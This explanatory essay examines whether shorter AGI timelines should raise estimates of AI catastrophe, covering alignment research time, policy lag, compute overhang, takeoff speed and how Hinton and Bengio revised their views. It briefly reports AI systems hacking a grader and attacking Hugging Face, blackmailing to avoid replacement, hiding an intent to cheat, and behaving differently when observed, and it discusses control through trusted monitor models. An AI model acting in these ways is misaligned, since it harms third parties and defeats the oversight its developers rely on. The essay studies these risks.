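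Another objection is that Soares took his examples from mathematics and theoretical physics, which are unusually serial. Engineering can go much faster when a country puts many people and much money into it, as happens in wartime. His defenders answered that engineers need a well-specified problem, and nobody yet knows how to align a highly capable AI even in principle. The argument therefore depends on whether alignment mostly needs new theory or mostly needs careful testing and improvement of existing methods. Soares himself listed observing how existing systems behave as one of the more parallel kinds of work, and several researchers said that little current alignment work seemed serial to them.

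AI could also do the serial steps faster than people can. In a discussion of *Anthropic and taking technical philosophy more seriously*, one side argues that people only need to build an AI that they can hand the work to and that will faithfully pursue their interests, even on long conceptual tasks they cannot check. The other side replies that this is circular, because building such an AI may itself require the slow philosophical work. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person could do 25 years of serial work in two and a half years, but developers could use the same AI to reach dangerous abilities sooner.

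Nobody knows how many serial years alignment needs, so the chance of having enough time falls gradually as timelines shorten, rather than all at once at Soares's cut-off. For example, a forecaster might consider every figure from 0 to 30 years equally likely. The chance of having enough time is then 50% if AGI arrives in 15 years and 17% if it arrives in 5. If the forecaster instead thinks the work is almost entirely parallel, the chances for the two dates differ much less, and the difference depends mainly on how many people are available.

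### The growth and training of the field

An earlier AGI date reduces even the research that can be done in parallel, because a growing field does more work each year. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the past growth of effective altruism, a movement that has paid for much alignment research, at 10–25% a year. If the number of researchers grows by 25% a year, the last two years of a ten-year timeline contain 40% of the decade's work. With 10% growth they contain 28%, and with no growth 20%. So if the field is growing, moving AGI from ten years away to eight removes more than a fifth of the research.

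New researchers also need training. Even a large recruitment drive two years before AGI cannot give recruits five years' experience in time, and existing researchers have to take time off research to supervise them. Forethought expects that on a short timeline the field would run out of trained people before it ran out of money, because organisations would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully so quickly. Recruiting school and university students makes much more sense if AGI is ten or twenty years away.

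But the AI safety field may grow faster as AGI gets closer than it has in the past. GPT-3 persuaded some people to take AI risk seriously, and stronger systems should persuade more. If a shorter timeline doubled the field's growth rate, the extra recruits would make up for part of the lost time. They would help most with work that newcomers can do quickly, such as testing models, and least with work that requires years of experience.

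### Laws and treaties

Governments also need time to respond to AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. He notes that in only four years AI went from barely managing one coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

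International agreements are slower still. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The first nuclear explosion was in 1945, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968. A similar delay starting now would end well after the dates most current forecasts give for AGI. Governments sometimes act faster, and many closed schools and borders within weeks in early 2020, but they could do that with powers and officials they already had. A treaty on AI would also need inspectors and some way of checking what happens inside data centres.

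Chip controls are an example of a policy that could be realistic on a long timeline but not on a short one. Very few factories can make the most advanced chips, and they rely on machines from a single company, so the United States and China could together make sales conditional on safety rules. They would first have to agree that the danger is real, then learn to track large numbers of chips, and then punish cheating. Ten or fifteen years might be enough for that. If AGI is three years away, the two governments would have to do most of it at the same time, and start before they agreed it was necessary.

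In remarks quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says that companies should voluntarily set their own standards because laws can take time and AI is advancing very quickly. Voluntary standards save time, but companies still face competition that discourages each of them from slowing down first.

### Warning incidents

Safety researchers hope for warning shots, incidents serious enough to change policy but small enough to recover from, because an accident can persuade people who ignored arguments. These incidents are most likely while AI can cause real damage but not yet a catastrophe, so their number depends on how long that stage lasts. If they happen on average once every two years, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−D/2), where D is the length of the stage in years. The chance is 39% for a one-year stage and 86% for a four-year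 stage.

This stage cannot last long if AGI arrives early, but it could also be short if AGI arrives late, because progress could be very fast in the final years.

The industry had something like a warning shot in the summer of 2026. During an evaluation, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked, and tried to hack the program grading them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says the incident was one of two things that convinced him AI development must slow down. So a warning came despite fast progress, and at least some of the people in charge took notice.

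He also worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, governments had a year at most to respond before a far worse incident became possible. Even a clear warning may therefore leave too little time to act. Developers may also learn less from tests designed to produce such warnings safely if models behave well when they recognise a test.

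### Early arrival and fast takeoff

Several of these mechanisms get worse if takeoff is fast, and many people expect an early AGI to improve faster than a late one. Forethought gives two reasons. First, AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or expanding chip production. Software improvements take effect fastest and AI will probably automate them first, so an early takeoff is likely to run mainly on software. Second, if each improvement in AI is difficult, expensive or slow, AGI will arrive later and also take longer to go far beyond human level.

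A fast takeoff is dangerous partly because developers hope to control stronger AI systems with weaker ones that they trust. The weaker systems would monitor the stronger ones, help train them, find security holes and do alignment research. This might work if the strongest system is only slightly more capable than the trusted one. If abilities jump several levels within weeks, the trusted system will soon be too weak for the job, and people will have little time to notice that something is wrong.

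However, both of Forethought's reasons mostly concern what an arrival date is evidence of, rather than its effects. If AGI has not arrived by 2045, AI has probably turned out to be hard to improve, which would also make takeoff slow. But a late arrival could instead result from a ban, as in the scenario Kokotajlo imagined for 2042. A ban would not make improvements harder to find, so takeoff could then be just as fast, or faster if computing power has piled up unused. The link between early arrival and fast takeoff therefore gives a forecaster who shortens a timeline a reason to raise a catastrophe estimate, but most of that increase would come from learning that AI is easier to improve than the forecaster had thought, rather than from having less time to prepare. Easier improvement would make both early arrival and fast takeoff more likely.

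### What Kokotajlo told Christiano in 2022

A short exchange from 2022 brings all of these mechanisms together. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had published a list of his agreements and disagreements with the far more pessimistic Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the comments, Christiano asked whether some of his disagreements should change if he had shorter timelines. He guessed that there was about a 15% chance of a singularity by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. By "singularity" he seems to have meant roughly the point at which the world economy doubles every year or two.

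Daniel Kokotajlo answered that most of the disagreements would remain. But he thought that if Christiano gave a singularity by 2030 a 50% chance, Christiano should also expect a faster takeoff, with power more concentrated in one project. In Kokotajlo's view, Christiano should then expect less competent governments, less effective policy and coordination, less progress in alignment and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), fewer useful warning shots, and a significantly higher probability of doom.

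Kokotajlo then described the future he thought Christiano had in mind. In 2035 people still control huge bureaucracies of cheap, clever AI systems that lack a few crucial skills. Those systems have caused minor disasters, so politicians understand the danger and there are probably treaties. Alignment research has had 13 more years, with ten times as many brilliant researchers, each with at least five years' experience. Forecasters have good data on the remaining progress, and the singularity is still at least five years off. Kokotajlo gave that world a better than 50% chance of turning out all right, but he did not expect it to come about.

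Little of the benefit in Christiano's description would come from the date itself. His 2035 is safer because AI has become useful and alarming well before it becomes dangerous, and because people have responded sensibly. Thirteen years without visible progress, followed by a sudden breakthrough, would bring few of these benefits.

Another reader was surprised by Christiano's dates, because he had written in his post that transformative AI was more likely to be years away than decades. Christiano explained that he had meant the time between AI's first large effect, such as raising economic output by 10%, and a transformation of the world. So his timelines were fairly long, but he thought takeoff could take only years, and possibly months.

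Someone can expect shorter timelines and still reject some of the reasons on this list. A commenter who put the chance of a singularity by 2030 at 50–55% agreed that takeoff would be faster and warning shots fewer, but expected governments to respond more strongly as AI automated more jobs. The commenter also thought that most of the valuable alignment research would happen very near the singularity anyway. On that view, having less time beforehand adds much less danger than Kokotajlo supposed.

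### Forethought's comparison of 2027, 2035 and 2045

Forethought made a more systematic comparison in a January 2026 note, which it described as rough research. It considered scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. This milestone may come somewhat before AGI.

| | By end of 2027 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely leader | One of today's leading US companies | Probably the US, with a substantial chance of China | US and China about equally likely |
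| Takeoff | Rapid and mostly through software | Probably slower | Probably slowest |
| State of preparation | Little AI use by governments, no binding international agreements | Eight more years of research and of experience with AI | Eighteen more years of both |

Forethought thinks an AI takeover is probably less likely if AGI arrives on the later dates, because more people and money will have gone into preventing one and fields such as mathematics, cybersecurity and philosophy will have advanced further. A slower takeoff would also help trusted AI systems keep stronger ones under control. Forethought's main reason for doubt is that today's kind of AI might be unusually safe, and a later AGI is more likely to be of some other kind. It gives no takeover probability for any of the three dates, so its comparison supports a lower risk if AGI arrives later but doesn't show how much lower.

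It does estimate how well the future would go if people avoid a takeover, and these estimates do not improve steadily with time. Two contributors made separate estimates, and both rated the 2035 scenario best, at about 30–50% more valuable than the 2027 one and 55–90% more valuable than the 2045 one. A very early date makes it easier for a few people in the leading country to seize power, while a late date makes it more likely that an authoritarian government leads. The contributors' estimates of the risk of other global catastrophes, such as war and engineered pandemics, rose from 1.5–3% in the 2027 scenario to 4.5–5% in the 2045 one. These guesses are too rough to rank the dates, and the contributors said that on another day they might have put the 2027 scenario first. But the guesses show that someone can think a later AGI is less likely to take over without thinking that later is better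 in every way.

### Asking for more time in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, was calling for slower development to allow more time for safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it is helping to build its successors. He fears this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI. He believes "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use the time to advance alignment.

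According to The Indian Express, he wants that time for alignment, interpretability, more thorough testing and better "operational excellence" inside the companies. In his essay, he adds that the public needs time to decide how society should use AI. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's, to check whether it keeps its promises. Without these checks, a company might use an agreed slowdown to catch up. He also proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

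Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. Models then could not deceive people well or act coherently on their own, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. On this view, the value of a year depends on which AI systems researchers have during it, and one year with today's models could contribute far more than another twenty with nothing better than GPT-3. Soares would value those twenty years much more than Amodei does, because theorists could have used them. Moving a forecast from 2050 to 2030 therefore removes twenty years of preparation on Soares's view, but on Amodei's the loss depends on how many of those years would have come with models worth studying.

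The same disagreement affects how much extra time people ask for. Interpretability and testing can largely be done in parallel, and a big company could plausibly do a great deal of both in a year or two. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He does not think researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI help. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than the delay he wants, so he thinks international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate a deal.

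In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposes legislation that includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. This would slow the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. A regulator could lengthen the period substantially. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version.

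Lifland and his co-workers used their forecasting model to estimate how much these measures would delay a superhuman AI researcher, which would fully automate AI research, and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The figures are medians of wide distributions:

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
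| Waiting period of 14 days throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

They also estimated that delaying a pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training) by six weeks, while other research continued, would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though they think this figure is slightly too low. For the longer waiting period, they generously assumed that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Even then, the delay is less than six months. To gain the year or two that Amodei wants, governments would need a much longer waiting period or additional limits on AI research.

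## Why might an earlier arrival leave the danger unchanged or reduce it?

Anyone who wants to slow AI down for safety's sake assumes that conditional risk falls as AGI comes later. Some people think it stays roughly level, or even rises. If they are right, a forecaster who brings AGI forward has little reason to raise a catastrophe estimate on account of the lost years. (McAleese also points out that delay leaves humanity exposed for longer to other existential risks, but that concerns the total danger and not the danger from AI.)

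### Computing power that piles up during a delay

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known case for an early AGI in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023. He argued that a gradual transition gives people time to understand AI, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the passage that readers disputed most. In it, Altman divided the possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether takeoff is slow or fast, and wrote that many at OpenAI considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest combination. He thought short timelines would make coordination easier and would make a slow takeoff more likely by reducing the compute overhang.

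A late AGI with an equally slow takeoff would be at least as safe as an early one, since people would have the same time during takeoff and more time before it. Altman's case therefore depends on takeoff being slower if AGI comes early.

A compute overhang is computing power that exists but developers have not yet put to use. Suppose that going from AGI to far beyond human level takes 1,000 times the compute of the first AGI, and that the world's supply triples every year. If the first AGI already uses every chip its developer can get, growth in compute alone would get the developer there in about 6.3 years. If the developer could immediately get 100 times as much compute, it would need only another tenfold increase, which would take about 2.1 years. Better algorithms would shorten both periods.

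Whether a later AGI means a larger overhang depends on why it is late. If the world stops AI research for ten years while chips keep improving, developers could afterwards build AGI quickly and cheaply. If developers work on AGI throughout those ten years, they use better chips as these become available, so less of an overhang builds up. One LessWrong reader also pointed out that an AGI built very soon would arrive while companies could still greatly increase their spending on compute, which is itself a large overhang.

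AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* examines a legal cap on training compute, the policy most likely to create an overhang. A cap leads to a later jump only if the government suddenly lifts it or companies evade it, and if companies can then catch up with where they would have been. They probably couldn't catch up completely, because developers learn from each training run how to do a larger one, and AI products bring in the money and talent for the next. Some ways of slowing AI, such as making compute more expensive, don't leave unused chips behind. AI Impacts considers the general claim that slowing AI causes faster progress later "far too strong".

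A complete halt to research would probably delay AGI somewhat, even if chips kept improving. Suppose half of progress comes from better and more plentiful chips and half from better algorithms, and a two-year halt stops only the work on algorithms. Developers would jump ahead by one year's progress when the halt ended, but AGI would still arrive about a year later than without it.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson argues that an earlier AGI could come with either a faster or a slower takeoff. He measures takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. If AGI is easier to build, it arrives earlier and takeoff is faster. When he lowers his median estimate of the compute needed for AGI with 2020 algorithms from 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP, his probability of a takeoff shorter than a year rises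 from about 25% to about 40%. But if the difficulty of AGI is held fixed, AGI arrives earlier when takeoff is slower, because weaker AI starts speeding up research sooner. In his model, making takeoff two years shorter delays AGI by three years.

So Altman's combination is possible, but how likely it is depends on why the forecast date became earlier. If the reason is that AI has turned out to be easier to improve than expected, a faster takeoff is also more likely.

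In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), early arrival also tends to come with fast takeoff. In 17% of simulations, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take less than about 70% as long as the last if only the AI's research judgement improved. The share is 35% among simulations in which AI outperforms the best human coders by 2027. Kokotajlo isn't sure this correlation is right. Part of him expects takeoff to be extremely fast on longer timelines, because vast amounts of compute will have built up and the first methods to reach AGI will use it inefficiently.

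### The chips built since 2023

A year after Altman's essay, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to build AI chips. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* argues that this is hard to reconcile with his argument about overhang, because more chips bring AGI closer and also leave more compute available once takeoff starts.

One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* defended Altman's $7 trillion chip plan by imagining that investors ignored AI for 20 years while the price of compute halved every two and a half years. Compute would become 256 times cheaper, the project would cost about $27 billion, and somebody could train a dangerously powerful system with little warning. The commenter argued that if developers instead used each new chip immediately, they would find safety problems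 along the way. Another commenter replied that nobody was proposing to ignore AI for 20 years. In this commenter's view, the question was whether a successful OpenAI should also help build many more chip factories, and anyone worried about a large supply of chips should not want to add to it.

The industry has built them anyway. The critical essay's author later added that OpenAI had secured compute deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in 2025. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) says the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, but it also gives a doubling time of seven months, which implies growth closer to 200-fold. It describes the boom as the release of an earlier overhang. Before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to making AI chips.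 By May 2026 demand exceeded supply, and rents for four-year-old chips were rising steeply.

This gives Altman some support, since few AI chips are now idle. But a developer can reassign chips that are in use. A company whose AI could do its researchers' work would have good reason to move chips from chatbots to research, and it could try to rent more. There is plenty to rent, because most AI compute is used outside the leading developers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. OpenAI's internal forecast is that its data-centre capacity will grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to at least ten in 2027.

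That growth will be hard to keep up. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI expects larger projects to take longer to build, and Second Thoughts reports a common expectation that AI will be using most of the world's advanced chip production by 2030. A company that built AGI after reaching those limits could not quickly get ten times as much compute. Altman's reasoning therefore favours AGI arriving after the building boom rather than during it, which is close to the opposite of what he wanted to show.

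His argument still holds against one kind of delay, a halt to training that ends suddenly after chip factories have kept running. It doesn't support speeding up chip production, and it doesn't give people who shortened their timelines because of this spending a reason to expect a slower takeoff.

His claim about coordination has held up somewhat better. Second Thoughts describes a race led by only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, with Chinese developers about eight months behind. Two leaders can reach an agreement more easily than ten. However, one LessWrong reader objected in 2023 that releasing ChatGPT had both shortened timelines and intensified the race, and so had damaged the coordination that was supposed to make an early arrival safe.

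### AI that learned from human writing

An AGI that arrives within a few years will probably be a descendant of today's language models, which may be easier to align than other kinds of AI. Language models learn a lot about what people value from the human writing in their training data. Forethought contrasts them with a hypothetical AI that learns from scratch by winning strategy games such as StarCraft. Developers would have to teach that AI about human goals, while a language model already has the concepts and only needs further training to act on them. Jan Leike made a similar case when he led alignment research at OpenAI, adding that language models do not start out as agents pursuing their own goals and that developers can change their objectives fairly easily.

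If an AGI descended from language models is safer than other kinds, early arrival reduces the danger only if a later AGI is less likely to descend from them. For example, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15% from an AGI descended from language models and 30% from any other kind. If an AGI built in 2030 has a 90% chance of descending from language models and one built in 2045 has a 50% chance, the overall risks are 16.5% and 22.5%. That six-point difference would cancel a six-point increase in risk from having less time to prepare.

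Evidence since 2025 shows that knowing what people value does not guarantee that a model will behave well. In 2025 Anthropic placed models from several developers in a simulated company and found that many of them sometimes blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. That company was simulated, but the Hugging Face attack in 2026 had a real victim. The models involved could presumably have explained why people would object.

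The other advantage of language models is that people can read the reasoning they write before they act, but that reasoning has become less dependable. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a model penalised for writing down its intention to cheat learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. Astra's shorter reasoning under observation is another sign of the problem. If developers cannot rely on written reasoning, they lose one of the few ways to catch a model that behaves well only when observed.

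All this raises the conditional risk for an early AGI, but the alternatives may be worse. An AI trained from scratch might deceive people just as readily and produce no readable reasoning. Someone could raise the 15% in the example to 25% because of the record of 2025 and 2026 and still think the earlier AGI slightly safer.

A more serious problem is that today's systems are already moving away from the kind the argument describes. Companies have greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning since 2024, and AI Futures Project expects it to use most training compute eventually. A model that has spent most of its training being rewarded for success has more in common with an AI trained to play StarCraft than GPT-3 did. Kokotajlo also expects new kinds of AI to follow soon after AI starts speeding up research dramatically. If so, AGI could begin as a language model in 2028 and design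 a quite different successor within a year or two. The first system's safety would then help only if it made the successor safe too.

Forethought still thinks later arrival is probably safer overall. The argument gives a reason to expect a smaller preparation effect, but how much smaller depends on two untested guesses about how much safer language models are and how long AI will continue to be built from them.

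### Safety work that has to wait for better AI

Ten extra years before AGI may add little if researchers can do the most useful work only in the last year or two. In his 2023 essay, Altman wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. AI Impacts also considers time more valuable near the end, when researchers have stronger models to study and people have a clearer idea of what dangerous AI looks like. The same applies to governments, which usually regulate things they can see.

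On this view, the length of the final stage matters far more than the date AGI arrives. Suppose an ordinary year lowers the conditional risk by 0.2 percentage points and a year in the final stage lowers it by five. Losing ten ordinary years then adds two points of risk, as much as shortening the final stage by about five months. A forecaster who moved AGI from 2050 to 2040 would hardly need to change their conditional estimate, unless the same evidence also suggested a shorter final stage.

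Soares would disagree, partly about whether experiments on strong models can replace decades of theory, and partly about whether AI can produce that theory.

In 2023, OpenAI planned to use AI first to help people evaluate the outputs of more complex models, and later to come up with new alignment techniques. This can work only if AI becomes useful for alignment research before it becomes dangerous, and if people find the research easier to check than to do themselves. The second condition is plausible for an experiment with a measurable result, such as whether a monitor catches more sabotage, but much less plausible for a theoretical argument about how a system far more capable than its designers will behave, because a mistaken argument can be as persuasive as a correct one.

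AI also speeds up the research that makes AI more dangerous. Suppose people working without AI would need K years to get from the first AI that is useful for alignment research to the first one that is dangerous. If AI multiplies the speed of capabilities research by c and the speed of alignment research by a, then

length of the final stage = K / c

alignment work done in it = K × a / c,

where the second line counts years of work at the old human pace. With K = 6, the possibilities include:

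| Speed-up of capabilities research (c) | Speed-up of alignment research (a) | Length of the final stage | Alignment work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 years | 6 years' worth |
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 years | 6 years' worth |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 years | 3 years' worth |
| 4 | 8 | 1.5 years | 12 years' worth |

If AI speeds up alignment and capabilities research equally, the amount of alignment work stays the same, but governments and the public have four and a half years less to react. Automating alignment research makes the final stage safer only if AI speeds up alignment more than capabilities.

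The results from 2026 are better evidence of how much AI progress has sped up than of how much alignment research has. If AI progress runs at 1.7 times the human pace, as METR's November report implies for Anthropic, and alignment research has not sped up at all, a final stage that would take six years at human pace leaves time for only 3.5 years' worth of alignment work. But METR measured scores on capability benchmarks, and alignment has no comparable index, so nobody knows whether alignment research is keeping up.

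AI labour could speed up alignment research more than capabilities research, or less. Much capabilities research has to wait for compute-heavy experiments, so alignment work that needs few of them might gain more. But AI learns tasks most easily when they have clear success criteria, and capabilities research has many such tasks.

AI's usefulness for alignment research also depends on whether people can trust its work. An AI that recognises tests and behaves well in them could still do careless or deliberately misleading research, and its results would be hardest to check where people need the most help. Developers can reduce this problem by having several different models check each other, or by giving AI only tasks whose results people can verify. The second precaution leaves the theoretical questions to people, who need calendar time to answer them.

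The claim that early years add little is strongest if alignment research is mostly experimental and AI can be trusted to do much of it. Even then, the recent acceleration is worrying because it shortens the stage in which the useful work is supposed to happen.

### How difficulty changes the value of time

As the argument from lost time itself implies, the date matters little if alignment is very easy or practically impossible. A simple model shows how strong this effect is. Suppose AGI causes a catastrophe if people have not solved alignment when it arrives, and never otherwise. Suppose also that in each year before then they have the same chance of solving it, so that the average time needed is m years. The conditional risk for an AGI that arrives T years from now is then the chance that they are still working on it:

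r(T) = e^(−T/m).

Moving AGI from 20 years away to 5 has the following effect:

| Difficulty of alignment | Average time needed (m) | Risk if AGI is 20 years away | Risk if AGI is 5 years away | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 1 year | Almost 0% | 0.7% | 0.7 points |
| Intermediate | 10 years | 13.5% | 60.7% | 47 points |
| Practically impossible | 500 years | 96.1% | 99.0% | 3 points |

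Losing the same 15 years matters a great deal in the middle row and hardly at all in the others. For any two dates T₁ and T₂, the increase is largest when m = (T₂ − T₁) / ln(T₂/T₁), which is about 11 years here. This value lies between the two arrival dates, so lost time matters most to someone who expects the work to take about as long as the time available.

Few people are certain which row describes the world, so a realistic forecaster has to average over them. Consider two who both think AGI is 5 years away:

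| | Weight on easy / intermediate / impossible | Risk if AGI is 20 years away | Risk if AGI is 5 years away | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 40% / 20% / 40% | 41% | 52% | 11 points |
| Second forecaster | 10% / 80% / 10% | 20% | 58% | 38 points |

Their present estimates, 52% and 58%, are similar, but when AGI seemed 20 years away, the second forecaster would have given about half the first one's figure, and has since raised it by more than three times as many points. The size of a catastrophe estimate is therefore a poor guide to how much of it comes from a short timeline. Somebody at 95% may think that alignment is hopeless on any date, while most of another person's 30% may come from now expecting AGI fifteen years sooner.

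The model exaggerates the contrast in two ways. It treats alignment as either solved or unsolved, although partial solutions can lower the risk and take less time. It also assumes that companies will use a solution as soon as it exists. If alignment is easy but makes a product slower or more expensive, a company in a close race might skip it, and extra years could help by giving governments time to require it. The date would then matter more in the easy case than the table shows.

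Extra years could also help in the practically impossible case, if governments used them to agree not to build AGI at all. Such an agreement would lower f(t), the probability that AGI arrives in a given year, but the conditional risk would stay close to 100%. Someone who stated only "doom given AGI" would therefore report the same figure before and after the agreement.

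## Did the people who changed their estimates give timelines as the reason?

To find out whether a shorter timeline raised someone's catastrophe estimate, we would need their timeline and risk estimate at two dates, for the same question, and their own explanation of the change. Hardly anyone has left a record that complete. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, put his estimate above 80% in December 2023 and said it had been about 20% two years earlier. We can't tell from these two numbers alone whether he expected AGI sooner or had changed his mind about something else.

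Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Joe Carlsmith, Toby Ord and Daniel Kokotajlo have left more to work with, though each record has gaps.

### Hinton's 10 to 20%

Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, and in 2023 both began to warn publicly that AI might cause a catastrophe. When Hinton left Google that May, he said he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so.

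In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, from December 2024, Hinton first gave a 50% chance that AI smarter than people would arrive in five to 20 years. He then changed the range to four to 19 years because the first had been his guess a year earlier. Counted from 2023 and 2024 respectively, both ranges run from about 2028 to about 2043. He therefore made his big revision in or before 2023, and his expected dates stayed the same during 2024.

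Hinton does not seem to have published a risk figure before 2023, so nobody can measure how far his estimate rose. Since then he has usually said 10 to 20%, but for several different questions:

- On BBC Radio 4 in December 2024 he gave 10 to 20%, according to ZME Science. The Conversation describes his figure as the chance of human extinction within three decades.
- On CBS in 2025 he gave the same range for AI eventually taking control away from humans, TechSpot reports.
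- In a talk summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he gave 20% for catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years.

Newspapers treated the BBC figure as an increase from an earlier 10%, but when the interviewer asked Hinton whether he had changed his analysis, he answered "not really". He kept the same range even though, according to Fortune, he also said in the CBS interview that AI had developed faster than he expected and that AGI could be ten years away or less.

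One reason may be that the range is based on intuition. In a June 2025 podcast interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he called it "just gut", based on the hope that enough clever people with enough resources will find a way to build AI that never wants to harm us. At a METR event in June 2024, he had said that his own view was that the risk is above 50%, but that he quoted 10 to 20% to take account of people he knows who think it is lower. Because the range includes other people's opinions, it need not change when his own timeline does.

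In the podcast interview, he said he became worried when he realised that digital intelligence has a great advantage over biological intelligence. People can pass knowledge to each other only through sentences, and the listener's brain has to work out what to change, whereas copies of an AI model can share what they have learned directly by exchanging parameter values.

Someone who accepts this has a reason to expect AI to overtake people sooner and then to go well beyond human level. Going that far would make AI harder to control regardless of whether it arrived in 2030 or 2070, so accepting this is a common cause of shorter timelines and higher catastrophe estimates.

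Hinton's timeline still had an effect. He told the Nobel Prize interviewer that he had always thought superintelligence was a long way off and that people could worry about it later. He said that most people don't think about the problem until it gets close, and that it is now close. A shorter timeline can therefore raise a risk estimate by making someone examine the danger for the first time. This attention effect is separate from the preparation effect, because a person who had studied the same arguments in 1995 might have reached the same conditional risk with decades still to go.

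### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio described his change of mind in much more detail in an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He recalls reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which warns that people could lose control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument but did not change his research, because human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away.

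When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures, but within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, although he thought its developers probably hadn't changed the design fundamentally. He had also been working for more than two years on a method that might close the remaining gap. He now expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

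By 2023, Bengio had known Russell's argument for about four years. The main new fact was that the machines it describes might be close, and his concern grew in the same few months that his timeline shortened. None of the other histories gives better evidence that someone changed their mind because of a timeline.

But he gives other reasons too. He accepts Hinton's point about digital hardware, and notes that speech carries only about 39 bits per second. He realised that language models had learned a lot about people and society that criminals or hostile states might exploit, and that anyone could cheaply retrain a harmless model for malicious purposes. He then began reading more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable. As with Hinton, the shorter timeline led him to look harder at a problem that had already existed in 2019.

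In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, published in June 2023, Bengio also argues that people will have more time to prepare and adapt if superhuman AI takes many more decades. He adds that work on countermeasures should start as soon as possible because society adapts slowly and governments are slow to put policies in place. He does not say how much of his concern comes from having too little time to prepare. He also worries about a takeoff in which AI's intelligence grows too quickly for people to adjust, which could happen whether timelines are short or long.

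Bengio (2023) stressed timelines in his July testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. He said that recent advances had led many top researchers, including Hinton, LeCun and himself, to revise their estimates of when human-level AI would arrive. If Bengio described LeCun's view correctly, LeCun is a counterexample to the idea that shorter timelines lead to high catastrophe estimates, because in April 2024 LeCun put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 0.01%. Hinton says LeCun believes that people will always stay in control because they build the machines and can make them obedient. Someone who thinks human-level AI would pose almost no risk whenever it arrived has little reason to raise their estimate when they expect it sooner.

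### A ten-year estimate

Bengio's FAQ includes a formula that shows how strongly a near-term estimate depends on the timeline. He asks readers for four probabilities, all on the assumption that governments do not significantly change regulation:

- P_A is the chance that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- P_B is the chance that someone then deliberately tells such an AI to do something catastrophic.
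- P_C is the chance that someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- P_D is the chance that existing defences protect us if either of those things happens.

The risk is then

P = P_A × [1 − (1 − P_B)(1 − P_C)] × (1 − P_D).

The square bracket is the chance that at least one of the two misuses or mistakes happens, if they are independent.

In July 2023 Bengio told an interviewer that he estimated about a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome. One of his inputs was a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade, so the other factors must have multiplied to about 40%.

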